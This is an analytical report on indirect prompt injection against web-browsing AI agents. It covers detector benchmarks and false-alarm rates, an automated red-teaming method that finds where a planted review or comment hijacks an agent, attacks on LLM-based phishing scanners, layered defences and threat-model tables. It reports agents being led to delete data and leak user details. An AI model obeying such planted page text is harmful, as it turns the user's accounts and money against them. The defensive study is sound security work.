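| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 (14.32%) | 91.30 (15.10%) | 91.55 (13.82%) |
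| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 (20.99%) | 88.96 (21.21%) | 89.67 (19.13%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 (25.32%) | 89.54 (20.98%) | 87.44 (27.64%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 (4.03%) | 84.89 (3.77%) | 84.44 (4.84%) |

BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' own detector, has 0.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on the collection's paired pages and penalised it unless it scored the attacked page clearly higher than its clean copy. This teaches the detector to tell an attack from the ordinary instructions on a page, such as button labels and help text. To check a page, it scores short overlapping sections and uses the highest score, so a long page has more chances to cause a false alarm.

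The small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, also costs far less to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. At those prices, checking the 1.2 billion pages in the crawl study would cost about $216,000 with BrowseSafe-Guard and at least $22.7 million with a frontier model.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, while the general models received only a written policy. Its high scores also mostly reflect blatant attacks, since about 96 percent of the instructions in the collection are explicit. Only 65 of the 38,675 pairs involve manipulated rankings or reviews, so the detector has seen few examples like the kettle review. Attacks also keep changing, and the number of combinations of attack type, position and goal in the collection rose from 481 at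 the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026.

### Why page views catch different attacks

Every attack in the test was present in all the page views, but detectors often caught an attack in one view and missed it in another. On Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that tried to change the agent's role or preferences, or told it which tools it had. Recall fell by only about 4 points for attacks that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, plausibly because a blatant command is recognisable in any view, while a subtler one is easier to spot when the markup shows where it sits on the page.

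Checking several views of a page catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7 percent of attacks in its best single view and 87.7 percent when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. It also flagged 35 percent of clean pages in the accessibility tree alone, so the combined false-positive rate must be at least about that high.

Screenshots need a detector that can read images. The researchers trained one that reached an F1 of 93.32 with a false-positive rate of 6.08 percent. General models varied widely: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did almost as well on screenshots as on text, while GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78 on text to 38 on screenshots. A detector's score on HTML is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects an agent that works from screenshots. If a builder can run only one check, it should cover the exact view that the agent receives.

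### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the pages in the test contained an attack, compared with about 8 per million in the public crawl. On a million pages like those in the crawl, in HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard would flag all or nearly all of the 8 affected pages, along with 1.35 percent of the clean ones, or about 13,500 pages. Only about one alarm in 1,700 would be real. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 225 hours to check them all.

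The detector is the same in every row of the next table, and only the share of affected pages changes.

| Affected pages per million | Attacks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (public crawl) | 8 | 13,500 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 13,500 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 13,400 | 42% |
| 500,000 (the test) | 490,000 | 6,750 | 99% |

Chen and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, which lowered the false-positive rate on HTML to 0.83 percent with almost no loss in F1. This helps only a little, because it still means 8,300 false alarms per million pages. With GPT-6 Astra, there would be about 143,000.

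For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 8 in a million. The test has too few clean pages to measure a rate that low. A detector that flagged none of its 9,175 clean pages could still have a false-positive rate of about 300 in a million. Phrase matching did reach roughly 9 in a million, so it suits a search of the whole web even though it is crude. A classifier could then sort the matches, but it could not catch attacks that the phrases had missed.

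The researchers' own collection began with pages flagged by a deployed classifier or a set of suspicious text patterns. Only 5.3 percent of the distinct pages passed a later vote by three larger models. The strict voting rule will have excluded some real attacks, but most of the initial alarms were probably false.

### Why an agent's own traffic may differ

The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound because it leaves out instructions in images, in most other languages and in unfamiliar wording, as well as pages behind logins and pages that a server shows only to agents.

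A crawl also counts pages, while an agent's risk depends on which pages it visits. The crawl gives a forgotten page the same weight as a popular product page, but an attacker will choose pages that agents are likely to open. The share of attacked pages could therefore be much higher in an agent's traffic than in a crawl. That share cannot be calculated from *BrowseSafe++*, which gives the number of suspicious pages but not the total number the agent read.

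A false alarm in a crawl wastes a reviewer's time, but in an agent it can stop the user's task. If an agent reads 20 clean HTML pages per task and each page has an independent 1.35 percent chance of a false alarm, about 24 percent of tasks will have at least one. At the 7.40 percent rate for Markdown, about 79 percent will.

An agent can often work around a blocked page, so the loss is smaller in practice. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 6.9 percent of clean pages when Chen and colleagues placed it in front of an agent that read Markdown, and the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 97.9 to 91.2 percent. A builder could reduce the loss further by letting the agent read a flagged page but requiring it to ask before sending or buying anything afterwards.

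### Looking for places where an instruction would work

A site owner can also find out where a planted instruction would succeed before anyone plants one. This is a form of red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own system to find its weaknesses. Syros, Rose and colleagues, in *MUZZLE*, automated it for agents working on copies of web applications, including a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified-advertisements site. The operator supplies a harmless task and a list of outcomes that must not happen, such as the deletion of a code repository. The program then works in three phases:

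1. The agent carries out the harmless task while the program records what it reads and does. A language model uses the record to rank the places where someone could add text, according to how visible they are to the agent, what access they require and how much text they hold.
2. The program puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked place and repeats the task to see where the text reaches the model. It then drafts an instruction for that context and tries different versions on the model alone, which is quicker than running the whole agent.
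3. The program plants the most promising version, runs the agent from start to finish and checks the outcome. If the agent read the instruction and ignored it, the program rewrites it. If the instruction never reached the model or arrived cut off, the program tries another place.

The researchers ran this process 100 times, five times for each combination of goal, model and agent software. In 44 runs, the agent fully carried out the attacker's goal. On all three sites, attacks worked best when placed in replies and comments. New forum posts usually disappeared under later ones before the agent saw them.

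The program's success depended heavily on where it planted the instruction. In a small comparison on the code-hosting site, it could plant an instruction only once, without revising it. It succeeded in two of five runs in the place it had ranked highest, but never in a randomly chosen place or in an issue's title, which was too short for the text.

Some attacks crossed from one application to another. In two of five runs, a reply to a classified advertisement led the agent to use stored credentials to log in to a separate database tool and delete a table of orders. Testing either application alone would have missed this attack.

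For the kettle shop, a tool like this would probably single out the review box. The owner could then shorten reviews, hold them for moderation or label them more clearly, and repeat the test. False alarms are much less of a problem than with a page detector, because the tool reports an attack only after it has worked in the test copy. One run on the forum took about 15 minutes, so the method is practical for testing one site but not for checking pages as an agent visits them.

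The 44 percent success rate can't be applied to current products, because the agents tested had no dedicated defences and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which are well behind today's best models. A test that finds no vulnerabilities is also weak evidence of safety, since it shows only that one automated attacker failed against one agent.

### When the scanner becomes the target

A scanner that uses a language model reads the same hostile text as the agent it protects. PortSwigger warns that AI-based vulnerability scanners are attractive targets because they often run inside a company's network, log in to its applications and can reach systems that outsiders cannot. If the model mistakes a stored comment for part of its plan, the scanner might change account settings or copy data from an administrator's page into a public form. A detector that only returns a score can at worst give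 the wrong verdict, though that may be all the attacker wants.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested this on language models used to recognise phishing. They made 2,000 imitation login pages, each with planted text in one of eight places, and gave four models the HTML, a screenshot and the address. Without the planted text, all four models recognised every imitation page as phishing. With it, they failed at these rates:

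| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | With added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The added defences marked the page content as untrusted, supplied the real web addresses of the brand in question and checked that the answer had the required format. With these defences, GPT-5 did worse on altered copies of 25 real phishing pages than on the imitation pages, failing in 8.9 percent of cases, while the other three models failed about as often or less often. The defences also raised the share of 250 legitimate sites that Gemma 3 flagged from 6.5 percent with the short prompt to 25.2 percent, while GPT-5 stayed at about 1 percent. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may resist better.

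Koide and colleagues counted as failures not only wrong verdicts but also refusals and answers that the next program could not read, because an attacker benefits if the detector stops working and the system lets the page through. Developers therefore have to decide how to treat a scanner's refusals. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 42 percent of attacked HTML pages and 18 percent of clean ones. Counting refusals as alarms raises its false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5 to 23.6 percent, but counting them as clean results lets an attacker get a page through by provoking a refusal.

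### One layer of defence, or false confidence?

The argument for scanning is that it stops careless attackers with little effort and slows down persistent ones. Chen and colleagues tested an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without the BrowseSafe-Guard detector. The detector blocked 94.5 percent of the pages with the original instructions. When an attacker rewrote the instructions after each failure, the detector reduced the attacker's success rate after eight attempts from 78.9 to 60.4 percent. Alarms also give a security team a record of attacks that the agent happened to ignore.

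The same experiment also supports the opposite case. After 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 84.2 percent of tasks with the detector in place, compared with 93.6 percent without it. The detector had passed the page as clean in 848 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in an application, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack either.

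High scores on a detector's own test can add to the false confidence. Syros and colleagues tried nine existing detectors on the instructions that their program had written, placed in the pages as the agent saw them. One caught 90 percent but also flagged 98 percent of clean pages. The others caught at most 32 percent, although all nine had scored nearly perfectly in their own evaluations. This was partly because the surrounding page made the instructions harder to detect. Llama Guard 4 recognised 60 percent of them in isolation but only 14 percent within a page. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the Llama Guard models, which are designed to detect harmful content in general. The sample of clean pages was also small, at 109.

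A scanner does harm if a company responds to a good score by letting its agent act more freely. An agent that used to ask before each payment might stop asking when the scanner has passed the page, and an attacker who gets past the scanner then gains more than before.

Lan and Kaul's experiment shows how much can depend on the remaining limits. After the hidden-text check, their system uses a larger model to look for manipulation in the text and a fixed program to check each request the agent tries to send. The program blocks requests to sites outside an approved list and blocks changes to data if the user asked only for information.

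| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hidden-text check | 86.9% |
| Hidden-text check and larger model | 39.2% |
| Both, and fixed rules for requests | 0.88% |

The fixed rules blocked most of the attacks the detectors had missed, without needing to recognise an instruction. They also blocked 1.7 percent of harmless tasks. The researchers built the attacks to exercise each layer, so the final figure is weak evidence of how the system would perform against real attackers. In a further test, they disguised harmful requests in polite business language. The larger model caught only 39 percent of these, and the rules caught another 59 percent. The remaining 2 percent succeeded because the wording led the system to treat a change as something the user had asked for, which switched off the rule against making it.

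## How should a threat model for agent-read pages be drawn up?

Developers use a threat model to decide which requests the agent may send, and to which sites, before fixed rules like Lan and Kaul's can block anything. A threat model has five parts, which are assets, adversaries, entry points, trust boundaries (lines that data should not cross unchecked) and assumptions. The threat model for a page that agents read needs the same parts, but with different contents.

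### What changes in each part

A shop with human visitors protects its customers' logins and card details, its database and its reputation. An agent puts more within an attacker's reach, including the user's other signed-in accounts, the conversation so far, stored memories and money. The agent's answer also needs protection, because a slanted recommendation can cost the buyer money and the shop a sale even if no data leaks.

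Anyone who can write to any part of the page is a possible adversary. The older threat model treats a customer with a plain text box as weak because escaping stops them from adding code, but that customer can write to an agent's model as directly as the shop's developers can. One person can also pose as many customers. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes evidence that false participants in a group of AI agents can push the others towards a wrong conclusion. Twenty fake reviews praising a competitor's kettle might have a similar effect without containing any instructions.

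The threat model should also include writers who mean the user no harm, such as bloggers protesting against scraping.

The finished page is an input to the agent that reads it. Its entry points therefore include everything the server delivers, including headers, comments, frames and tool descriptions, as well as text that scripts add later. Web developers usually count only the places where a site accepts data, such as forms and URLs.

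The older trust boundaries separate one site from another, and a site's own code from what strangers submit. Neither boundary exists inside a language model. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". The developer therefore has to draw the boundary where the model's output becomes an action, and enforce it with ordinary software.

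David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Neither the kettle's seller nor a reviewer may spend the customer's money, so an agent that has read their words may not spend it either, unless the customer approves. The rule is easy to understand but strict, since an agent that had read a stranger's email could not use the owner's account to answer it.

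A threat model for agent-read pages differs from an ordinary web threat model mostly in its assumptions. A web developer can often assume that text is harmless if browsers neither display nor run it, and that a scanner receives the same page as a visitor. An agent's developer should assume that some planted instructions will work, that a server may send the agent a page nobody else gets, and that the user will see only the agent's answer. The developer also shouldn't assume that instructions found on the web will keep succeeding as rarely as they do today. Khodayari and colleagues point out that most of the instructions they found are fixed strings, and that more adaptive ones may follow as sites get better at recognising agents.

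### The shop page for people and for agents

The first table applies this method to a person who visits the kettle page with an ordinary browser.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Existing check | Worst outcome | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer review | any customer | active scan, sanitizer, moderator | a script takes over another customer's session | escaping or sanitizing |
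| Alternative text | sellers, customers who may post images | active scan, accessibility checker | text breaks out of the attribute and adds code | escaping attribute values |
| Text that CSS does not display | developers, plug-ins, customers who may style reviews | search engines' spam rules | the shop drops out of search results | limits on customers' styling |
| HTML comment | developers, plug-ins | passive scan for secrets | an attacker finds a password | removing comments before publication |
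| Structured data | shop software, indirectly sellers and customers | format validator | search results show a false price or rating | generating the data from checked records |
| HTTP header | operator, delivery network | passive scan of known headers | a wrong setting exposes a login cookie | correct settings |
| Advertisement in a frame | advertiser | same-origin policy, advertisement review | a scam or a malicious download | vetting advertisers, restricting the frame |
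| WebMCP tool | developers, any script in the page | content security policy, which limits scripts | a hostile script steals card details | allowing few outside scripts |

The second table has the same entry points and the same writers, but the reader is an agent.

| Entry point | Page views that carry it | What the existing check does with a planted instruction | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
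| Customer review | every view | scanner and sanitizer pass it; a moderator may notice | moderate text addressed to AI, label each author |
| Alternative text | HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree | passes it | show it to the moderator beside the image |
| Text that CSS does not display | plain text, HTML | passes it unless the sanitizer removes styling | forbid styling and the page's own hiding classes |
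| HTML comment | HTML | flags it only if it contains a listed word | remove comments |
| Structured data | HTML | passes it | leave out customers' text |
| HTTP header | none, unless the builder passes on the raw response | usually ignores invented headers | set an alert for unfamiliar headers that contain sentences |
| Advertisement in a frame | screenshot, sometimes the accessibility tree | the same-origin policy restrains scripts but not the agent | vet advertisements for text addressed to AI |
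| WebMCP tool | separate list from the browser | passes it | provide customers' text through a separate tool marked as untrusted |

The shop can easily close several of the hidden entry points. For example, it can remove HTML comments without affecting visitors. The visible review is much harder to secure. Correct escaping protects people by stopping scripts every time, which makes it one of the most reliable controls in the first table. But protecting agents depends on a moderator's judgement, and the review appears in every page view.

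### How the agent's permissions set the severity

The second table has no column for the worst outcome because the entry point hardly affects it. Once an instruction reaches the model, the possible damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The next table shows this for a single planted review, with each row adding to the damage in the rows above.

| What the agent may do | Worst outcome it adds | Control |
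|---|---|---|
| Summarise the page | a false or slanted answer | links to sources that the user can check |
| Open other pages, signed out | the attacker learns what the user told the agent | limits on where the agent can send requests |
| Use the user's shop account | a wrong order, or the user's address in a public review | approval for orders and posts, spending limit |
| Use all the user's accounts | theft of emails or bank details | separate sessions, checks on data that crosses between sites |
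| Run commands on the user's computer | deleted files or malicious software | an isolated machine without private files |

Unit 42 grades planted instructions by what the attacker wants. "Low" covers nonsense output and harmless attempts to stop scraping. "Medium" covers attempts to slant non-financial judgements, such as hiring decisions. Attempts at fraud are "high", and attempts to destroy data, leak sensitive information or crash the system are "critical". The researchers grade by intent because defenders rarely see which attack techniques succeed.

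Grading by intent is a sensible way to sort pages collected from the web, since whoever scans them cannot know which agents will read them. It works less well for a particular product, because the grade doesn't reflect whether the agent could carry out the instruction. The scale also ranks a leak of the developer's secret instructions above an unauthorised payment, although the payment would probably matter more to the person whose money the agent spends. Unit 42 notes that the impact grows with the agent's privileges. A developer who knows those privileges should grade by them first and use intent to decide which pages to investigate.

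### The developer's side

The developer of a shopping agent cannot list who writes to each page, because the agent may open any page on the web. It is easier to start with the agent:

1. List everything that puts text in front of the model, such as the page view, tool descriptions, stored memories and attached files.
2. For each tool, work out what an attacker could do with direct access to it. David C recommends this as the measure of the worst case.
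3. If the answer is unacceptable, remove the tool or restrict it with a check that does not rely on a language model.
4. Record what the model read and which tools it called.

An attacker with direct access to a payment tool, for example, could spend up to the card's limit, so the developer might set a lower limit and require the user's approval. An attacker with access to a tool that opens web addresses could send out anything in the conversation, so the agent needs limits on which addresses it can open. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests the task may not suit a language model.

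He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. This helps the agent's maker more than companies that use the agent. If the attacker practises with their own subscription, the failures appear only in the maker's logs, and the company may see nothing before the finished attack.

### What the published frameworks cover

Franklin and colleagues provide the broadest framework for hostile web content. They sort "agent traps" into six classes by the part of the agent's work that each one attacks. The table illustrates these classes with examples based on the kettle page.

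| Class | Target | Possible form on the kettle page |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | what the agent perceives | an instruction in a hidden block |
| Semantic manipulation | reasoning | reviews that repeatedly call one kettle the industry standard |
| Cognitive state | memory and learning | a false support number that the agent remembers |
| Behavioural control | actions | text that leads the agent to send out the user's address |
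| Systemic | many agents at once | a false stock warning that makes many agents order together |
| Human-in-the-loop | the person supervising | a long technical summary that the user approves unread |

This framework covers more than indirect prompt injection, because text in the second class need not contain an instruction. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which shopping agents on a budget chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. A security team that looks only for instructions would miss this influence. But the class has no clear limit, because a seller's own advertising also uses flattering language to influence the reader, and the framework offers no test for when persuasion becomes an attack.

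The evidence for the six classes is uneven. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin says that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a working demonstration. The paper, however, describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical, and one systemic trap, which splits an instruction between several sources, as still mostly hypothetical.

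Even the evidence for content injection needs checking. The paper cites Verma and Yadav's experiment as evidence that instructions in metadata and accessibility labels work, but none of the instructions in accessibility labels worked in that experiment. For a web developer, the framework is most useful as a list of effects to consider. It does not match attackers to the parts of a page they can write to, so it cannot replace the worked tables.

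OWASP publishes two lists of the ten main risks, one of which covers applications built on language models. The 2026 edition of that list draws on thousands of real incidents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection remains first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning that a system has too much power to act.

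The second list covers agents. Its first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which malicious content changes an agent's objectives, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) gives the example of hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into tools for stealing data. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

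These lists give teams a common vocabulary and help them argue for a budget. But a single planted review can fall under several entries. If it leads an agent to email the user's address to a stranger, it involves all three leading risks on the 2026 list. The entries describe weaknesses in an application, so a team still has to work out which parts of a page reach its model.

The 2026 list also refers readers to related frameworks from MITRE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, including indirect prompt injection. It helps a team describe the steps of an attack consistently after an incident. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes a general process for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, so a company could use it to decide who must approve an agent's permissions. NIST also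 publishes a more technical classification of attacks on AI, which groups them by whether they aim to disrupt a system, corrupt its output or steal data. Neither MITRE's catalogue nor NIST's framework is organised around the parts of a web page.

David C's guidance for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the most directly useful for design. David C tells developers where to put the boundary and warns them about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The guidance covers emails, CVs and web pages alike, so it does not deal with page views or cloaking. A team could use the NCSC's advice to set limits on the agent, a page table to find entry points, and the six trap classes to look for effects the team has missed.

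### Who is responsible?

The site owner's best argument is that the agent's developer makes nearly all the decisions that matter. Khodayari and colleagues assign "ultimate responsibility" to the developer because the developer chooses the model, the page view and the tools, and decides how to separate instructions from page content. Honest site owners also cannot protect anyone on a hostile site.

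Agent developers can reasonably ask shops to label and moderate reviews, because a shop knows which words on its pages strangers wrote and earns money from publishing them. But a developer is still responsible for letting an agent make payments based on a guess about who wrote what.

Trail of Bits' proposal to extend the same-origin policy to agents would give browser makers the main task. They are best placed to enforce such a rule because their software holds the cookies, loads every tab and can block a request regardless of the model's output. Websites became safer in the same way, through a browser rule that did not depend on every site behaving well.

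Browsers should check transfers even though they may not know which ones the user wants. If a strict rule would also block transfers the user asked for, that is a reason to involve the user or track data more precisely.

In some products, one company makes both the agent and the browser. OpenAI does this with Atlas, so it cannot leave a problem for another company to fix. With Claude for Chrome, Anthropic makes the agent and Google makes the browser. Anthropic can limit what its extension reads and does, but it does not control the browser's rules for extensions.

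Legal responsibility is even less clear. If a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, the law does not yet settle how to divide liability between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. Franklin and colleagues call this the "accountability gap" and propose that regulators distinguish content that an agent merely misunderstands from content deliberately designed to hijack it.

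This distinction would help with a scam site but not with many of the instructions now on the web. An employer who hides a line to catch automated job applications is deliberately steering a visiting agent, and so is a blogger who tells AI systems to output random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues say their results do not show that either websites or agents are "uniquely justified or at fault". A workable law would probably have to consider the writer's aim and the resulting harm, as well as whether the instruction was deliberate.

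Any such case would also need evidence, and Franklin and colleagues warn that it is difficult to trace an agent's output to the text that caused it. If the site cloaked the page, the agent's records may contain the only accurate copy of what the agent was shown. Agent operators therefore have a practical reason to keep the text the model received, although those records will contain private data and need protection.

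### Marking text that strangers wrote

A shop could label each review in its HTML as written by a customer. The agent's software could then keep reviews away from the part of the system that chooses actions, or at least tell the model where they came from. According to David C, Microsoft has found that such labels make prompt injection harder but cannot fully prevent it.

The mark also has to survive the conversion of the page. Extracting plain text would remove an HTML attribute, so the agent's software has to separate the reviews before converting them.

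A site's mark on a piece of text may lower the agent's trust in that text but must never raise it. A malicious site then gains nothing by marking hostile text as trustworthy. If the site leaves the text unmarked, the agent treats it with the ordinary level of suspicion. Marks therefore help only on honest sites, where they separate the seller's statements from a stranger's.

Franklin and colleagues suggest web standards that let sites declare which content they intend for AI. This could help an agent find a clean product description, but the agent must not treat the declaration as permission to follow instructions, because attackers also intend their text for AI. The researchers also propose reputation scores for websites. These could expose a scam site with a bad record, but a planted review on a respected shop's page would benefit from the shop's good score.

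### Access rules instead of planted instructions

Some site owners plant instructions because they have no better way to tell AI systems what is allowed. For example, an owner cannot use `robots.txt` or `llms.txt` to let an agent look at a kettle but require it to ask its user before buying one. AIPref, a proposed standard for what AI companies may do with content, cannot express that rule either.

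*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json` for this purpose. Each rule specifies an action, such as reading or clicking, the part of the page it applies to, and whether agents may perform it. A rule can also set a maximum rate or require a person's approval. The kettle shop could let agents read everything and fill a basket, require approval for the "buy" button, and forbid them to submit reviews.

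The agent's browser software checks these rules before each click and blocks forbidden clicks, even if the model chose them. Marro and colleagues designed the file to help honest sites and agents cooperate, but it could also limit some attacks. If a planted review contained an instruction to publish the customer's address as a new review, the shop's rule against submitting reviews would block the submission. An origin rule would not block it, because the data stays on the same site.

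The file also has a section for guidelines in ordinary language, for example that agents must not send other users direct messages. Software cannot check such a guideline reliably, so the agent passes it to the model. A malicious site could use this section to plant instructions, so Marro and colleagues tell developers to treat the file as untrusted. The file can also point agents to a different service for a task, and agents should treat that service with the same suspicion as any other link. As with marks, an agent can safely let the file add restrictions but should not let it grant new powers.

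An attacker could also exploit how the agent finds the rules. A page can link to its own version of the permission file, which replaces the site's main one. A hostile script in the kettle page could add such a link and so remove the rule against submitting reviews. The threat model would therefore need another row for the permission file and everyone who can change it.

Marro and colleagues accept that nothing forces an agent to obey the file. They expect large companies to comply because sites could block agents that break the rules and admit those that follow them. Major search engines have mostly respected `robots.txt` for similar reasons, while scrapers often ignore it. The researchers also concede that ad-funded sites have less reason to welcome agents, even obedient ones.

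*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes stricter enforcement through a file called `agents.txt`. An agent would declare its purpose with each request, and the server would apply the matching rule. In the paper's example, a personal agent may read up to 100,000 tokens a day, while a crawler that collects training data needs a licence. This can work only if the server can verify the declaration, because otherwise a crawler could claim to be a personal agent. Franklin and colleagues point out that reliable identification would also make cloaking easier.

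Khodayari and colleagues want access rules that machines can both read and enforce. Judging by their data, voluntary rules may not satisfy many owners. Of the 2,042 affected hosts, 1,795 had instructions to protect content and 1,864 had instructions to disrupt AI systems, so at least 1,617 had both. Because of the copying, these don't represent 1,617 separate decisions. Still, an owner who tells a crawler to repeat a phrase forever probably expects it to ignore voluntary rules.

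A permission file would suit owners who only want to state a rule. If they moved their notices there, the instructions that remained in pages would be more likely to be hostile, so a scanner's alarms would be more useful. A permission file would not replace the hidden line in a job advertisement, because the employer wants to catch applicants whose AI tools don't follow the rules.
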